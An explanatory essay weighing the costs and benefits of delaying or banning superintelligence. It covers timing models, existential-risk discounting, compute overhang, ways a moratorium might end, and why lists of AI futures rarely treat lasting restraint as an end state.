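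The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many combinations of risk and progress. In the last column, Bostrom discounts the future by 3 percent a year, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | Launch now | Launch now |
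| 50% | None | Launch now | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 0.1% | Launch now | 612 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

Without discounting, waiting thirty years or more is best in the model only if the risk starts above 90 percent. If research goes very quickly, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it hardly advances, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

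Discounting favours restraint because it reduces the value of the extra years of life that superintelligence might bring. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today, launching immediately is again the best choice in the model when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year.

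The short waits also depend on the simplifying assumption that people die at a constant rate. If they have 40 years left on average, that rate is 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the real one. With 0.75 percent in the formula, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is slightly too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but it is probably much more accurate. The simplification matters less for waits of several decades, because most people alive today would be old by then.

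Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a very capable system exists and researchers can study it directly. He advises reaching that point quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. This only works if people can keep the finished system contained and resist using it. Supporters of durable restraint want to stop earlier because they doubt people would do either.

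He also describes a case in which a much longer wait would make sense. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, people alive today would lose less from a fifty-year wait than they would now lose from a ten-year wait. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

A commenter on the forum objected that the calculation leaves out much of what people value, such as their children's happiness. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse its moral view as a whole, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. Another objection on the forum was that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Although the paper recommends no particular policy, Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, read it as mostly an argument for rushing, and called that position "abhorrent"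 in present circumstances.

### People who might live later

The result changes completely if people who do not yet exist count equally. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars, each of which might support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling around those stars would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

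Bostrom concluded that this is an argument for caution, even though it looks like one for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-year delay loses less than a billionth of what people could achieve, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view, waiting a year would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

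If people could not settle other stars without superintelligence, a permanent halt, unlike a temporary one, would forfeit nearly all of humanity's potential future. This is why Ord counts giving it up permanently as a failure. People would lose far less if they could reach other stars more slowly by other means.

Even a small chance that a halt becomes permanent therefore carries a large expected loss. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 20 percent today, and a halt planned for fifty years has a 5 percent chance of never ending. The halt would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 16 percent.

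Philosophers disagree about whether creating happy people makes the world better. Total utilitarians think it does, so they give great weight to the people who might live around other stars. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A thirty-year delay would change who met whom and when they had children, so almost nobody born a century from now would exist both with the delay and without it. On this view, the delay would deprive few particular future people of anything, which leaves the interests of people alive now to consider.

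Bostrom's two papers do not contradict each other, because he noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should care much more about speed. In 2026 he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

The conclusion of *Astronomical Waste* holds only if future lives are worth living and distant lives count almost as much as near ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a life today would count about 2.6 million times as much as a life five hundred years from now. But people can favour a long wait without being total utilitarians. Wanting their grandchildren to grow up, or music and science to continue, also gives them a reason to put survival ahead of speed.

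### Other dangers during the wait

A halt on AI would not protect anyone from nuclear war or engineered pandemics. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that engineered pandemics had a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and nuclear war 1 in 1,000. Together these risks come to about 0.035 percent a year, or roughly 1 percent over thirty years, 3 percent over a century and 30 percent over a thousand years. Natural dangers add very little. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that their chance of causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

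If a safe superintelligence would remove these dangers, waiting for it leaves humanity exposed to them for longer, which matters even to somebody who cares only about humanity's long-term survival. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs this added risk against progress in safety. In the model, people should launch when another year of research would improve their chances by less than another year of background risk would reduce them. If the background risk is d a year and research cuts the risk from AI by a fraction g each year, they should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to d / (d + g).

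The table applies this rule, and Bostrom's formula for people alive now, to a risk from AI that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% of them die | 8 months |
| People alive now, at the present death rate | 0.75% of them die | 11 years |
| Everyone, with Ord's guesses about pandemics and nuclear war | 0.035% chance of catastrophe | 39 years |
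| Everyone, if the background risk is far higher | 1% chance of catastrophe | 8 years |
| Everyone, with Ord's guesses and a halt that might never end | The same 0.035%, plus a 1% chance that the halt becomes permanent | 8 years |

Only one of these cases supports durable restraint. It requires concern for future generations, a low background risk, confidence that people will end the halt when they should, and steady progress in safety research, without which waiting gains nothing. The figures exclude any danger from the halt itself, such as a war over enforcement or a slide into tyranny.

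### Is standing still dangerous?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, for the sake of long-term survival, people should usually speed technology up rather than slow it down. In their basic model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. If δₜ is the risk at time t, the chance of surviving forever is

S = e^(−∫δₜ dt)

Humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if the yearly risk falls towards zero quickly enough for its total over all future years to stay finite. If technology stopped advancing, the yearly risk would stay the same, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Faster progress would shorten the time spent at each dangerous level. If the world had to pass through a stage with a 1 percent yearly risk, for example, the chance of catastrophe would be 39 percent if the stage lasted fifty years and 22 percent if it lasted twenty-five.

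They also explain why the risk might fall as people grow richer. Another purchase then means less to people and staying alive means more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and then fall as economies develop, as some kinds of pollution have.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the argument for speeding up fails if the risk peaks high enough. In the basic model, the argument holds however high the peak is, because it is better to get through the dangerous period quickly than to stay in it. People alive now might still prefer to stay at a lower level of risk that would probably not lead to catastrophe for centuries.

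Wealth may be a less reliable protection. A critic discussing *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also accepts that a failure to coordinate could stop the risk from falling.

The argument fits nuclear weapons better than superintelligence. Nuclear weapons create risk for as long as countries keep them, whereas much of the danger from superintelligence comes from building it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that stagnation can reduce this second kind of risk, because people never carry out the dangerous experiment. They also give an example in which safety measures improve over time, whatever happens to technology, and speeding technology up can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Alignment research during a halt could work like those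 safety measures, with people learning more each year while the systems stayed the same.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against halting all technology, but a much weaker one against halting a single technology while vaccines and disease monitoring keep improving.

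In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries about a broader stagnation. He compares humanity to a climber without ropes on a cliff, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays still. New ideas tend to get harder to find, so progress has depended on a growing number of researchers. But the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s. If women then had 1.5 children each on average, the population would eventually shrink by about two thirds every century. AI that could do research would make up for the missing scientists, but a ban would rule out the most capable kind.

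Population decline is a weak objection to a halt that ends in 2060, because there will probably be more people then than there are today. The objection is much stronger if the halt lasts three centuries, since a small and ageing society might lose the ability to respond to a new disease or to finish the alignment research it was waiting for.

### What people would still have

The losses from waiting are smaller if medicine keeps advancing without superintelligence. The MIRI draft treaty would allow specialised AI for diagnosis and drug discovery, and the general models of 2026 could keep helping scientists. If these tools prevented a third of the deaths that a superintelligence would prevent, the break-even for a year's wait would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 percentage points. Permitted tools could also add to the dangers, since a model that helps design vaccines might help somebody design a virus.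 A halt would probably slow some medical research, because limits on chips and AI research would affect biologists too.

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would end ageing. Even if it did produce a treatment, proving in human trials that the treatment added decades to people's lives could take decades. If a safe superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of saving the people who now die each year, a year's wait would break even by cutting the risk of AI killing everyone by about 0.15 percentage points. That risk is speculative too, and someone who doubts that AI could cure ageing because it will never be very capable should also doubt that it could kill everyone.

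### Who agreed to the risk?

A company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risks on eight billion people, including those who had said no. Few Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey wanted fast, unregulated development. Even if the gamble raised everyone's life expectancy, the company could wrong the people who died as a result, as a surgeon wrongs a heart patient by operating against her will.

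A ban would also harm people who did not agree to it. A woman with an incurable cancer in 2040 might gladly take a 20 percent risk of death for a good chance of a cure, and the law would forbid anyone to offer her that choice. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He does not address whether poor people would get the benefits as soon as rich people.

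He also rejects the idea that people have had enough life by about seventy. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. But people care about more than their own survival. The woman with cancer might refuse the gamble if it also put her children at risk, although they might want to take it for her sake.

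Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. On that view, a developer whose AI killed people would do something worse than a government that delayed a cure, even if the same number died. That makes restraint easier to defend, but the deaths during the wait would still matter. A government that chose to wait could reduce them by spending far more on research into ageing, which would also make a longer wait less harmful.

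## How could restraint end, and would ending it be dangerous?

A long wait is only worthwhile if people can end it safely. Governments might lift a ban on purpose, or exemptions might slowly erode it. A country might break the ban, or the states that enforce it might collapse. These endings would come with very different amounts of warning.

### Four ways out

In a planned exit, governments set a condition for removing the limits and remove them once they decide they have met it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes lifting a long moratorium once people have justified confidence that developing advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Until then, regulators would permit more kinds of AI as they came to understand the systems better. Observers would see this exit coming years ahead, because officials would publish draft criteria, scientists would argue about them, and chipmakers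 would raise money for new factories.

A ban can erode away without being repealed. In 1179 a council of the Catholic Church denied Christian burial to notorious usurers, which then meant people who charged any interest on loans. Theologians gradually accepted reasons to charge it, such as the profit a lender missed by not investing the money elsewhere. Pope Benedict XIV repeated the ban in 1745, but by the 1830s officials in Rome were telling priests not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate.

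A ban on superintelligence could weaken in the same way. A hospital might get permission for a model that plans treatments, then a drug company might get permission for a larger one that designs experiments, and after thirty years a licensed "medical" model could do most AI research. The first sign would be a growing list of exemptions. LawAI, a legal research group, suggests ways to keep AI rules up to date, including regular reviews, a statement of the law's purpose, and a competent body to update them. But that body would usually have the power to loosen limits as well as tighten them.

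A breakout might give almost no warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because articles about nuclear fission had vanished from their journals. A ban on publishing AI research would remove that kind of clue. Inspectors might instead first notice missing chips, unexplained power use, or specialists who were vague about their new jobs.

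The time available to respond to a breakout could also shrink without anyone cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. At first, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it has many more chips. In the main example, deterring a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, deterrence remains worth its cost for as long as a breakout could still succeed before the pause is due to end. The payoffs are invented, so the model doesn't predict how long a real treaty would last. But the shrinking response time is a good reason to limit the supply of chips as well as their use.

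Finally, an enforcing state could collapse. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had nuclear weapons in what became four countries. Russia took over its role in the main nuclear treaties, and the other three countries had given up their weapons by the end of 1996, so arms control can outlive a government that signed it. The agreement in the MIRI draft might not survive a collapse as well, because the United States and China must both agree to every decision, and a civil war in either could leave the council unable to act. Observers would probably notice inspectors going unpaid and missing visits before anyone started a forbidden training run.

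### The overhang objection

Chips would probably keep improving during a halt, because people would still want faster phones and games. Unused capability would build up, and developers could release it all at once when the halt ended. Critics call this an overhang. Belrose warns in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause could raise the chance that one or a few AIs suddenly become far more capable and gain immense power.

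Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. Over a 30-year halt, it would double twelve times, increasing by a factor of 4,096. A training run that cost $1 billion at the start of the halt would cost about $244,000 at the end, and $1 billion would pay for a run about 4,000 times as large.

The better chips would bring much less than thirty years of progress at once. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, multiplying compute by 4,096 adds 0.168 × ln 4,096, or about 1.4 units. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so the chips would add about two and a half years of progress at that pace. This estimate applies their formula far beyond their data and leaves out any gains from better methods.

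| Time for computing power per dollar to double | Gain over 30 years | Later cost of a $1 billion training run | Equivalent progress at the 2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 4,096 times | $244,000 | 2.5 years |
| 5 years | 64 times | $16 million | 1.3 years |
| 10 years | 8 times | $125 million | 8 months |

The jump could be far bigger if AI systems were already able to do AI research when the halt ended. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* identifies this problem in a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the proposal, a deal between the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but let computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion,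 in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year might therefore take about a day.

By the same rule, a 4,096-fold gain would make the explosion about 330 times as fast. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so the same gain would make the explosion 64 times as fast, and a year's progress would take about six days. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so both rules are largely guesswork. But even at the slower speed, people would have very little time to react.

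### Has it happened before?

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts reports in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) that he checked several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of an overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly advanced between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could put jet engines in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

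In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter suggested the Washington Naval Treaty as an example, because the American navy grew enormously after the treaty's limits ended in 1936. Heninger found that some of the tonnage data were wrong by a factor of ten. Another commenter pointed out that America built so many ships because it was at war.

AI's own history may provide a better example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had worked out many of the main ideas behind neural networks that recognise images, but computers were too slow for the networks to work well. Meanwhile, chipmakers kept making faster graphics chips for video games. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two of these chips and entered it in a leading image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent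 for the next best team. This shows that chips can improve for other customers until an old idea suddenly works, though it doesn't show what would happen after a legal halt, because nobody had banned neural networks.

### Would a halt slow the build-up?

Heninger thinks a halt would slow chip development, because AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips. Investors and students would also move to other fields, and students would be slow to return. If the doubling time for chips rose from 2.5 years to 10, the gain over thirty years would fall from 4,096-fold to 8-fold. This reply is strong if a treaty limits chip production, but weak if data centre construction continues, as it would under the AI Futures Project's treaty.

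Progress on methods would slow too, especially if researchers could not legally test new ones at scale. But Forethought expects a software overhang as well. Researchers could still come up with ideas they were forbidden to test, and after thirty years a few of those ideas might be very good.

Governments could also raise the limit in steps. Suppose they doubled the permitted size of a training run every year after a thirty-year halt. Because chips would still be improving, the limit would take about 20 years to reach the largest run that $1 billion could buy. Researchers could study each new generation of models before anyone built the next. This would remove most of the danger from an overhang if the treaty could still enforce the steps, but not if the halt ended in a breakout or a collapse.

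Catching up quickly might even reduce some risks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Developers who catch up quickly take the same steps but spend less time at each dangerous level. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month climb to AI better than any human expert lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. The result also assumes that taking a step twice as fast is no more dangerous, which people who worry about overhangs doubt.

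*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people who mention overhangs often don't specify their claim. An overhang could make a halt less useful than it looks, or worse than no halt. The first claim is very plausible for a thirty-year halt. The second is true only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than thirty years of alignment research and preparation did good.

### Could restraint become permanent?

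Heninger also doubts that governments would lift a ban on schedule. The people powerful enough to pass it would still be there when it came up for renewal, and the industry that opposed it would have less money.

Whaling is a good example of a pause that has lasted long past its planned review. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists worked out a method for setting safe catch limits, and when the commission refused to adopt it, the chair of the scientific committee resigned in 1993. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to allow commercial hunting. The pause is now forty years old, and lifting it would take a three-quarters majority.

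Forty years is still far from permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let an institution preserve itself almost indefinitely. Past institutions changed or fell because leaders died, successors reinterpreted their wishes, subordinates rebelled, or enemies invaded. With AGI, an institution could store a detailed record of its goals, or digital minds that shared them, and compare copies to correct errors. Loyal AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers who might rebel. If no rival was strong enough to attack it, the institution could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

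Finnveden and his colleagues claim that this would be possible, not that it will happen. Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in his writing about the future, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* he called it one of the weakest parts of his argument, partly because no detailed technical report supported it.

If AGI is needed for lock-in, people who refuse to build it also give up the best way to make their refusal permanent. A government in 2050 could ban superintelligence and teach every child to fear it, but could not stop a government in 2250 from lifting the ban.

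Parents can pass a religious prohibition down through dozens of generations without any help from AI. Many Jews have refused to eat pork for well over two thousand years, and genetic studies suggest that many groups in India have married almost entirely among themselves for more than a thousand.

But these customs survive even when some people break them, as when a Jew eats bacon, whereas a single superintelligence could end the ban. Nobody could have known in advance which customs would last, and people have forgotten most of those that died out. Even the Catholic Church, which has lasted for nearly two thousand years, gave up its rule against interest. A ban on superintelligence might therefore last for centuries if each generation found it convincing, but its founders could do little to guarantee that.

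Restraint could still become permanent by accident, for example if a shrinking population lost the ability to build advanced AI. The AI that restraint permits might also give a dictator some of the tools for lock-in. Software could watch everyone without being superintelligent, and a regime that lasted five hundred years would be bad even if it eventually ended.

### Designing the exit

A ban with a fixed expiry date is the easiest to end, because nobody has to do anything. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed when Congress did not renew it. A fixed date also lets every developer have its data centres ready by that day, which would make an overhang more dangerous. One advantage is that cheating becomes pointless near the end. In Gan's 36-month pause, a breakout that started in the last few months would not succeed before everyone was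 free to resume.

Renewal votes let people reconsider a ban on advanced AI without committing them to end it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The default outcome if nobody can agree is crucial, because the side that prefers it only has to cause delay. That side is the ban's opponents if the ban lapses without a vote, and its supporters if it continues.

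Governments could instead ask experts to decide when a condition for ending the ban has been met. This ties the ban to its purpose, but scientists may disagree about whether alignment is solved, and politicians may ignore scientists even when the scientists agree, as happened at the whaling commission.

Raising a ceiling in steps avoids a single decision to lift all restrictions. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes several versions, such as a rising cap on the capability of models that companies may use for AI research. Another would let companies advance as long as outside assessors judged their risk to be low enough, for example less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A company at that limit every month would create a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Supporters of durable restraint would want a far lower number. The AI Futures Project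 also points out that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the models are most capable, so the steps should get slower as the ceiling rises. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a ceiling on compute could also end suddenly if it expired, its condition was met, or the government repealed it.

A rule that is easy to lift is also easy to lift by mistake. Suppose that in each decade, each government has a 10 percent chance of wanting to end the ban while superintelligence is still unsafe, and an 80 percent chance once it is safe. If the governments decide independently, the chance of lifting the ban in either case depends on how many of them have to agree.

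| Who can end the ban | Chance of ending it in an unsafe decade | Chance of ending it in a safe decade |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two governments | 19% | 96% |
| Two governments together | 1% | 64% |
| Five governments together | 0.001% | 33% |

With five governments, the ban would last about thirty years longer than it was useful, on average, and many people would die waiting. Keeping the ban too long may still be a better mistake than ending it too early, because governments can reconsider a refusal to end it but might not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence.

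However, a rule that is too hard to lift gives its opponents a reason to leave. Japan spent decades trying to end the whaling moratorium, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters. The moratorium survived because Japan catches only a few hundred whales a year. A ban on superintelligence would probably not survive if even one country able to build it got tired of waiting and left.

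## Why do lists of AI futures seldom include restraint as an end state?

An end state is a condition that the people making a list consider lasting, such as extinction. People who list the possible futures of AI often leave out lasting restraint or treat it as a stage on the way to something else. One reason may be that a ban doesn't look final if one impatient country could end it. Some well-known lists, however, do include restraint as an end state.

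### What nine lists contain

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines twelve ways the world might turn out over the next 10,000 years. People hold AI back for good in two of them, according to the summary in Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017). In "1984", a surveillance state run by humans bans certain kinds of AI research. In "Reversion", people return to a society without modern technology, in the style of the Amish.

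Only "1984" resembles durable restraint. In the book's version of "Reversion", an engineered pandemic kills everyone who understands technology, robots tear down the cities, and the survivors farm with medieval tools. Their descendants couldn't build a computer even if they wanted to, so they aren't restraining themselves.

Two of Tegmark's other futures come close to restraint. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence exists only to stop anyone from making another, so somebody has already built what a ban would forbid. In "Egalitarian Utopia", people have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income. Innovation Vista, which sorts the twelve futures by how they deal with superintelligence, attributes its absence there to a lack of incentives. On that account, people have lost interest in the technology rather than decided that it is too dangerous.

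Nick Bostrom has included a halt to technological progress in three lists of possible futures. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he listed as one disaster a misguided world government, or some other static social order, that stops technological progress. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts long-term futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Posthumanity means a radical change in the human condition, such as a life expectancy of more than 500 years. On a plateau, technology levels off permanently before reaching that point, possibly because people decide to stop. In a 2013 paper, he made permanent stagnation one of four classes of existential catastrophe.

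*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Some dystopias are worlds that nobody wants, some are forced on everyone else by a few people, and some are "desired", meaning that most of their inhabitants prefer them. One of Ord's examples of a desired dystopia is a world that willingly renounces further technological progress and so has no defence against the natural disaster that eventually destroys it.

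More recent lists focus on AI. In 2023 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five "worlds of AI", from one in which progress fizzles out to one in which AI kills everyone. They compared the fizzle to nuclear power and asked in passing whether politics could stop AI too, then moved on to technical causes. The same year, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. The closest to restraint is "AI Disappoints", in which AI improves more slowly than hoped.

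*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, American leaders slow down for a few months to develop models they can monitor, then go on to build superintelligence. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI offer four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: a worldwide halt, an American government project to build superintelligence first, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other. Barnett and Scher want the halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries", but they expect people to lift it eventually.

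| List | What it covers | Time horizon | Lasting restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Disasters that kill everyone or permanently limit human potential | No limit | End state, as a disaster |
| Bostrom, 2009 | All long-term futures | Centuries to many thousands of years | End state, as one possible cause of a plateau |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Existential catastrophes | No limit | End state, as a form of stagnation |
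| Tegmark, 2017 | Worlds with and without superintelligence | 10,000 years | End state, in "1984" |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophes | No limit | End state, as a dystopia |
| Aaronson and Barak, 2023 | How far AI advances and what becomes of civilisation | None given | Absent, apart from one question |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Advanced AI in 2030 | 7 years | Absent |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | What follows if AI rapidly automates AI research | About 10 years | A stage lasting months |
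| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025 | Political responses to advanced AI | None given | A stage that could last centuries |

Five of the nine lists include lasting restraint as an end state, but Bostrom wrote three of those five, and none of the four lists published since 2023 includes it. A different selection of lists would change the count. Bostrom and Ord mostly discuss a halt to technology in general, and Tegmark describes a police state. Both are quite different from what Bernie Sanders or Eliezer Yudkowsky is asking for. None of the nine lists describes a world that bans superintelligence, keeps developing vaccines and aeroplanes, and renews the ban every few decades.

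### Starting too late or stopping too soon

Some lists could not have included durable restraint because of their scope, whatever their authors thought of it. A set of scenarios that ends in 2030 has no room for thirty years of restraint. Other works assume from the start that somebody has built superintelligence. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), for example, asks what people would do with their lives if everything had gone well. Narrow questions like these are reasonable, as long as readers don't mistake the answers for a complete list of futures.

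This doesn't fully explain the omission. Tegmark's chapter "Aftermath" follows one about an intelligence explosion, yet it includes futures in which nobody builds superintelligence.

Authors may also think they have covered restraint by including a technical plateau. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five scenarios for European policymakers and explores capability plateaus among other paths. But policymakers would need to prepare differently for a plateau than for a ban. Summaries of older lists can also leave out the choice to stop. An entry on the long-term future on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, describes Bostrom's plateau as a level "beyond which no further advancement is feasible", but omits his suggestion that people might be able to go further and decide not to.

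### Do people eventually build whatever they can?

The most general argument against lasting restraint is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Their short-term funding choices matter little, because general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make even a neglected technology easy to develop with a tiny effort. Better training methods would weaken a cap on computing power in much the same way.

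Bostrom admits that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research continued in other fields. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is therefore assuming the conclusion, unless they give a separate reason to think it would fail.

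The conjecture also has no deadline, so it would still be true if superintelligence arrived in 2300 after two and a half centuries of restraint. And it doesn't imply that people will use every capability they obtain. That is somewhat reassuring for a weapon that can be kept in storage, but much less so for a superintelligence, which could be dangerous as soon as somebody switched it on.

Bostrom gives separate reasons for doubting that people would choose a plateau. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue developing technology, although innovation now looks almost unstoppable. They would have to prevent every country and underground movement from carrying on. The decision would have to last for tens of thousands of years. And the means of enforcing it could not themselves transform the human condition, as worldwide mind control might.

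These are good reasons to doubt a permanent halt to all technology, but a ban on superintelligence would have to stop less. To keep the world on Bostrom's plateau, people would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology. If a ban on superintelligence held for two hundred years while biologists extended human lifespans to six hundred years, that world would count as posthuman in his scheme, and the ban would not appear in it.

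He is also less dismissive of plateaus than his four difficulties suggest. He thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapse and recovery, because a stable political system with powerful surveillance might choose to preserve the status quo. But he also lists intensive surveillance among the things that might make a society posthuman. Whether a police state could maintain a plateau therefore depends on how much surveillance a society can have before he would call it posthuman.

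Tegmark gives an economic reason for making his version a police state. If only some countries give up a powerful technology, he argues, the others will grow rich and strong enough to take over. His example is China, which invented gunpowder but fell behind in developing firearms and lost the First Opium War to Britain. Japan's restrictions on guns ended under similar pressure. The argument is weaker if governments believe the technology might kill whoever builds it.

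In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk seems committed to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path whatever people want. This criticism is only partly fair to Bostrom, who writes that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might not happen. But researchers in the field do tend to ask when a technology will arrive without asking whether it has to.

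The philosopher Robert Sparrow, reviewing Ord's book for Australian Book Review in 2020, replied that if nobody can stop a technology, nobody can regulate it either. That is too strong as a general rule, since governments made cars much safer without ever being able to get rid of them. It is more convincing for superintelligence. A rule that developers may build only safe systems requires somebody to stop the unsafe ones, and a government that can do that everywhere could probably enforce a ban.

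### A policy rather than an outcome

Many writers treat a halt as something governments do, and use the word "future" only for what happens afterwards. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, Barnett and Scher ask what a successful end state would be for each scenario. For the halt, they describe what would come after it, a mature science that lets people develop advanced AI cautiously. They rate the halt as low in risk of war, misuse and loss of control, and medium in risk of locking in something bad, but they list "Not a complete strategy" among its disadvantages.

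The people who most want a halt to advanced AI leave most decisions about what to do during a long moratorium until after it has begun. Perhaps an international laboratory would develop AI slowly, or people would first try to increase their own intelligence. Postponing these decisions is reasonable for researchers who think extinction may be only years away, but it means that even they have described very little of what the world would be like eighty years into a moratorium.

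Restraint is better described as a stage than as an end state if it is bound to end. A ban with even a small constant chance of failing each year will eventually fail, whereas extinction is permanent. Nobody in this sample gives that as the reason for leaving restraint out, but it probably makes a ban seem temporary.

Other futures are rarely required to be permanent. In Tegmark's "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology. That arrangement has to last for thousands of years as its human controllers change, and it seems at least as fragile as a ban. Bostrom accepts that even a posthuman civilisation might later revert to a human condition. If a list included only permanent conditions, it might contain very little except extinction.

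### Counting restraint as failure

Some authors include restraint but count it as a disaster. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines dystopias as worlds where civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible state with "little or no value". George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* clearly fits this description, but it is much less obvious why a peaceful society that had given up some technology would.

Ord compares each world with what humanity could have achieved. The EA Forum's entry on dystopias gives the example of a world where everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in the richest countries do today. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might still consider that world a dystopia because people could have created far more happiness.

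The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that on this view even a peaceful paradise on Earth lasting hundreds of millions of years would be a catastrophe on a par with nuclear war. If anything, Bostrom's categories rank the paradise as worse. He thinks humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war, so the war would not be an existential catastrophe, whereas a paradise that never developed further would be one. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the categories, but others will accept it because the paradise would prevent far more good lives than the war would.

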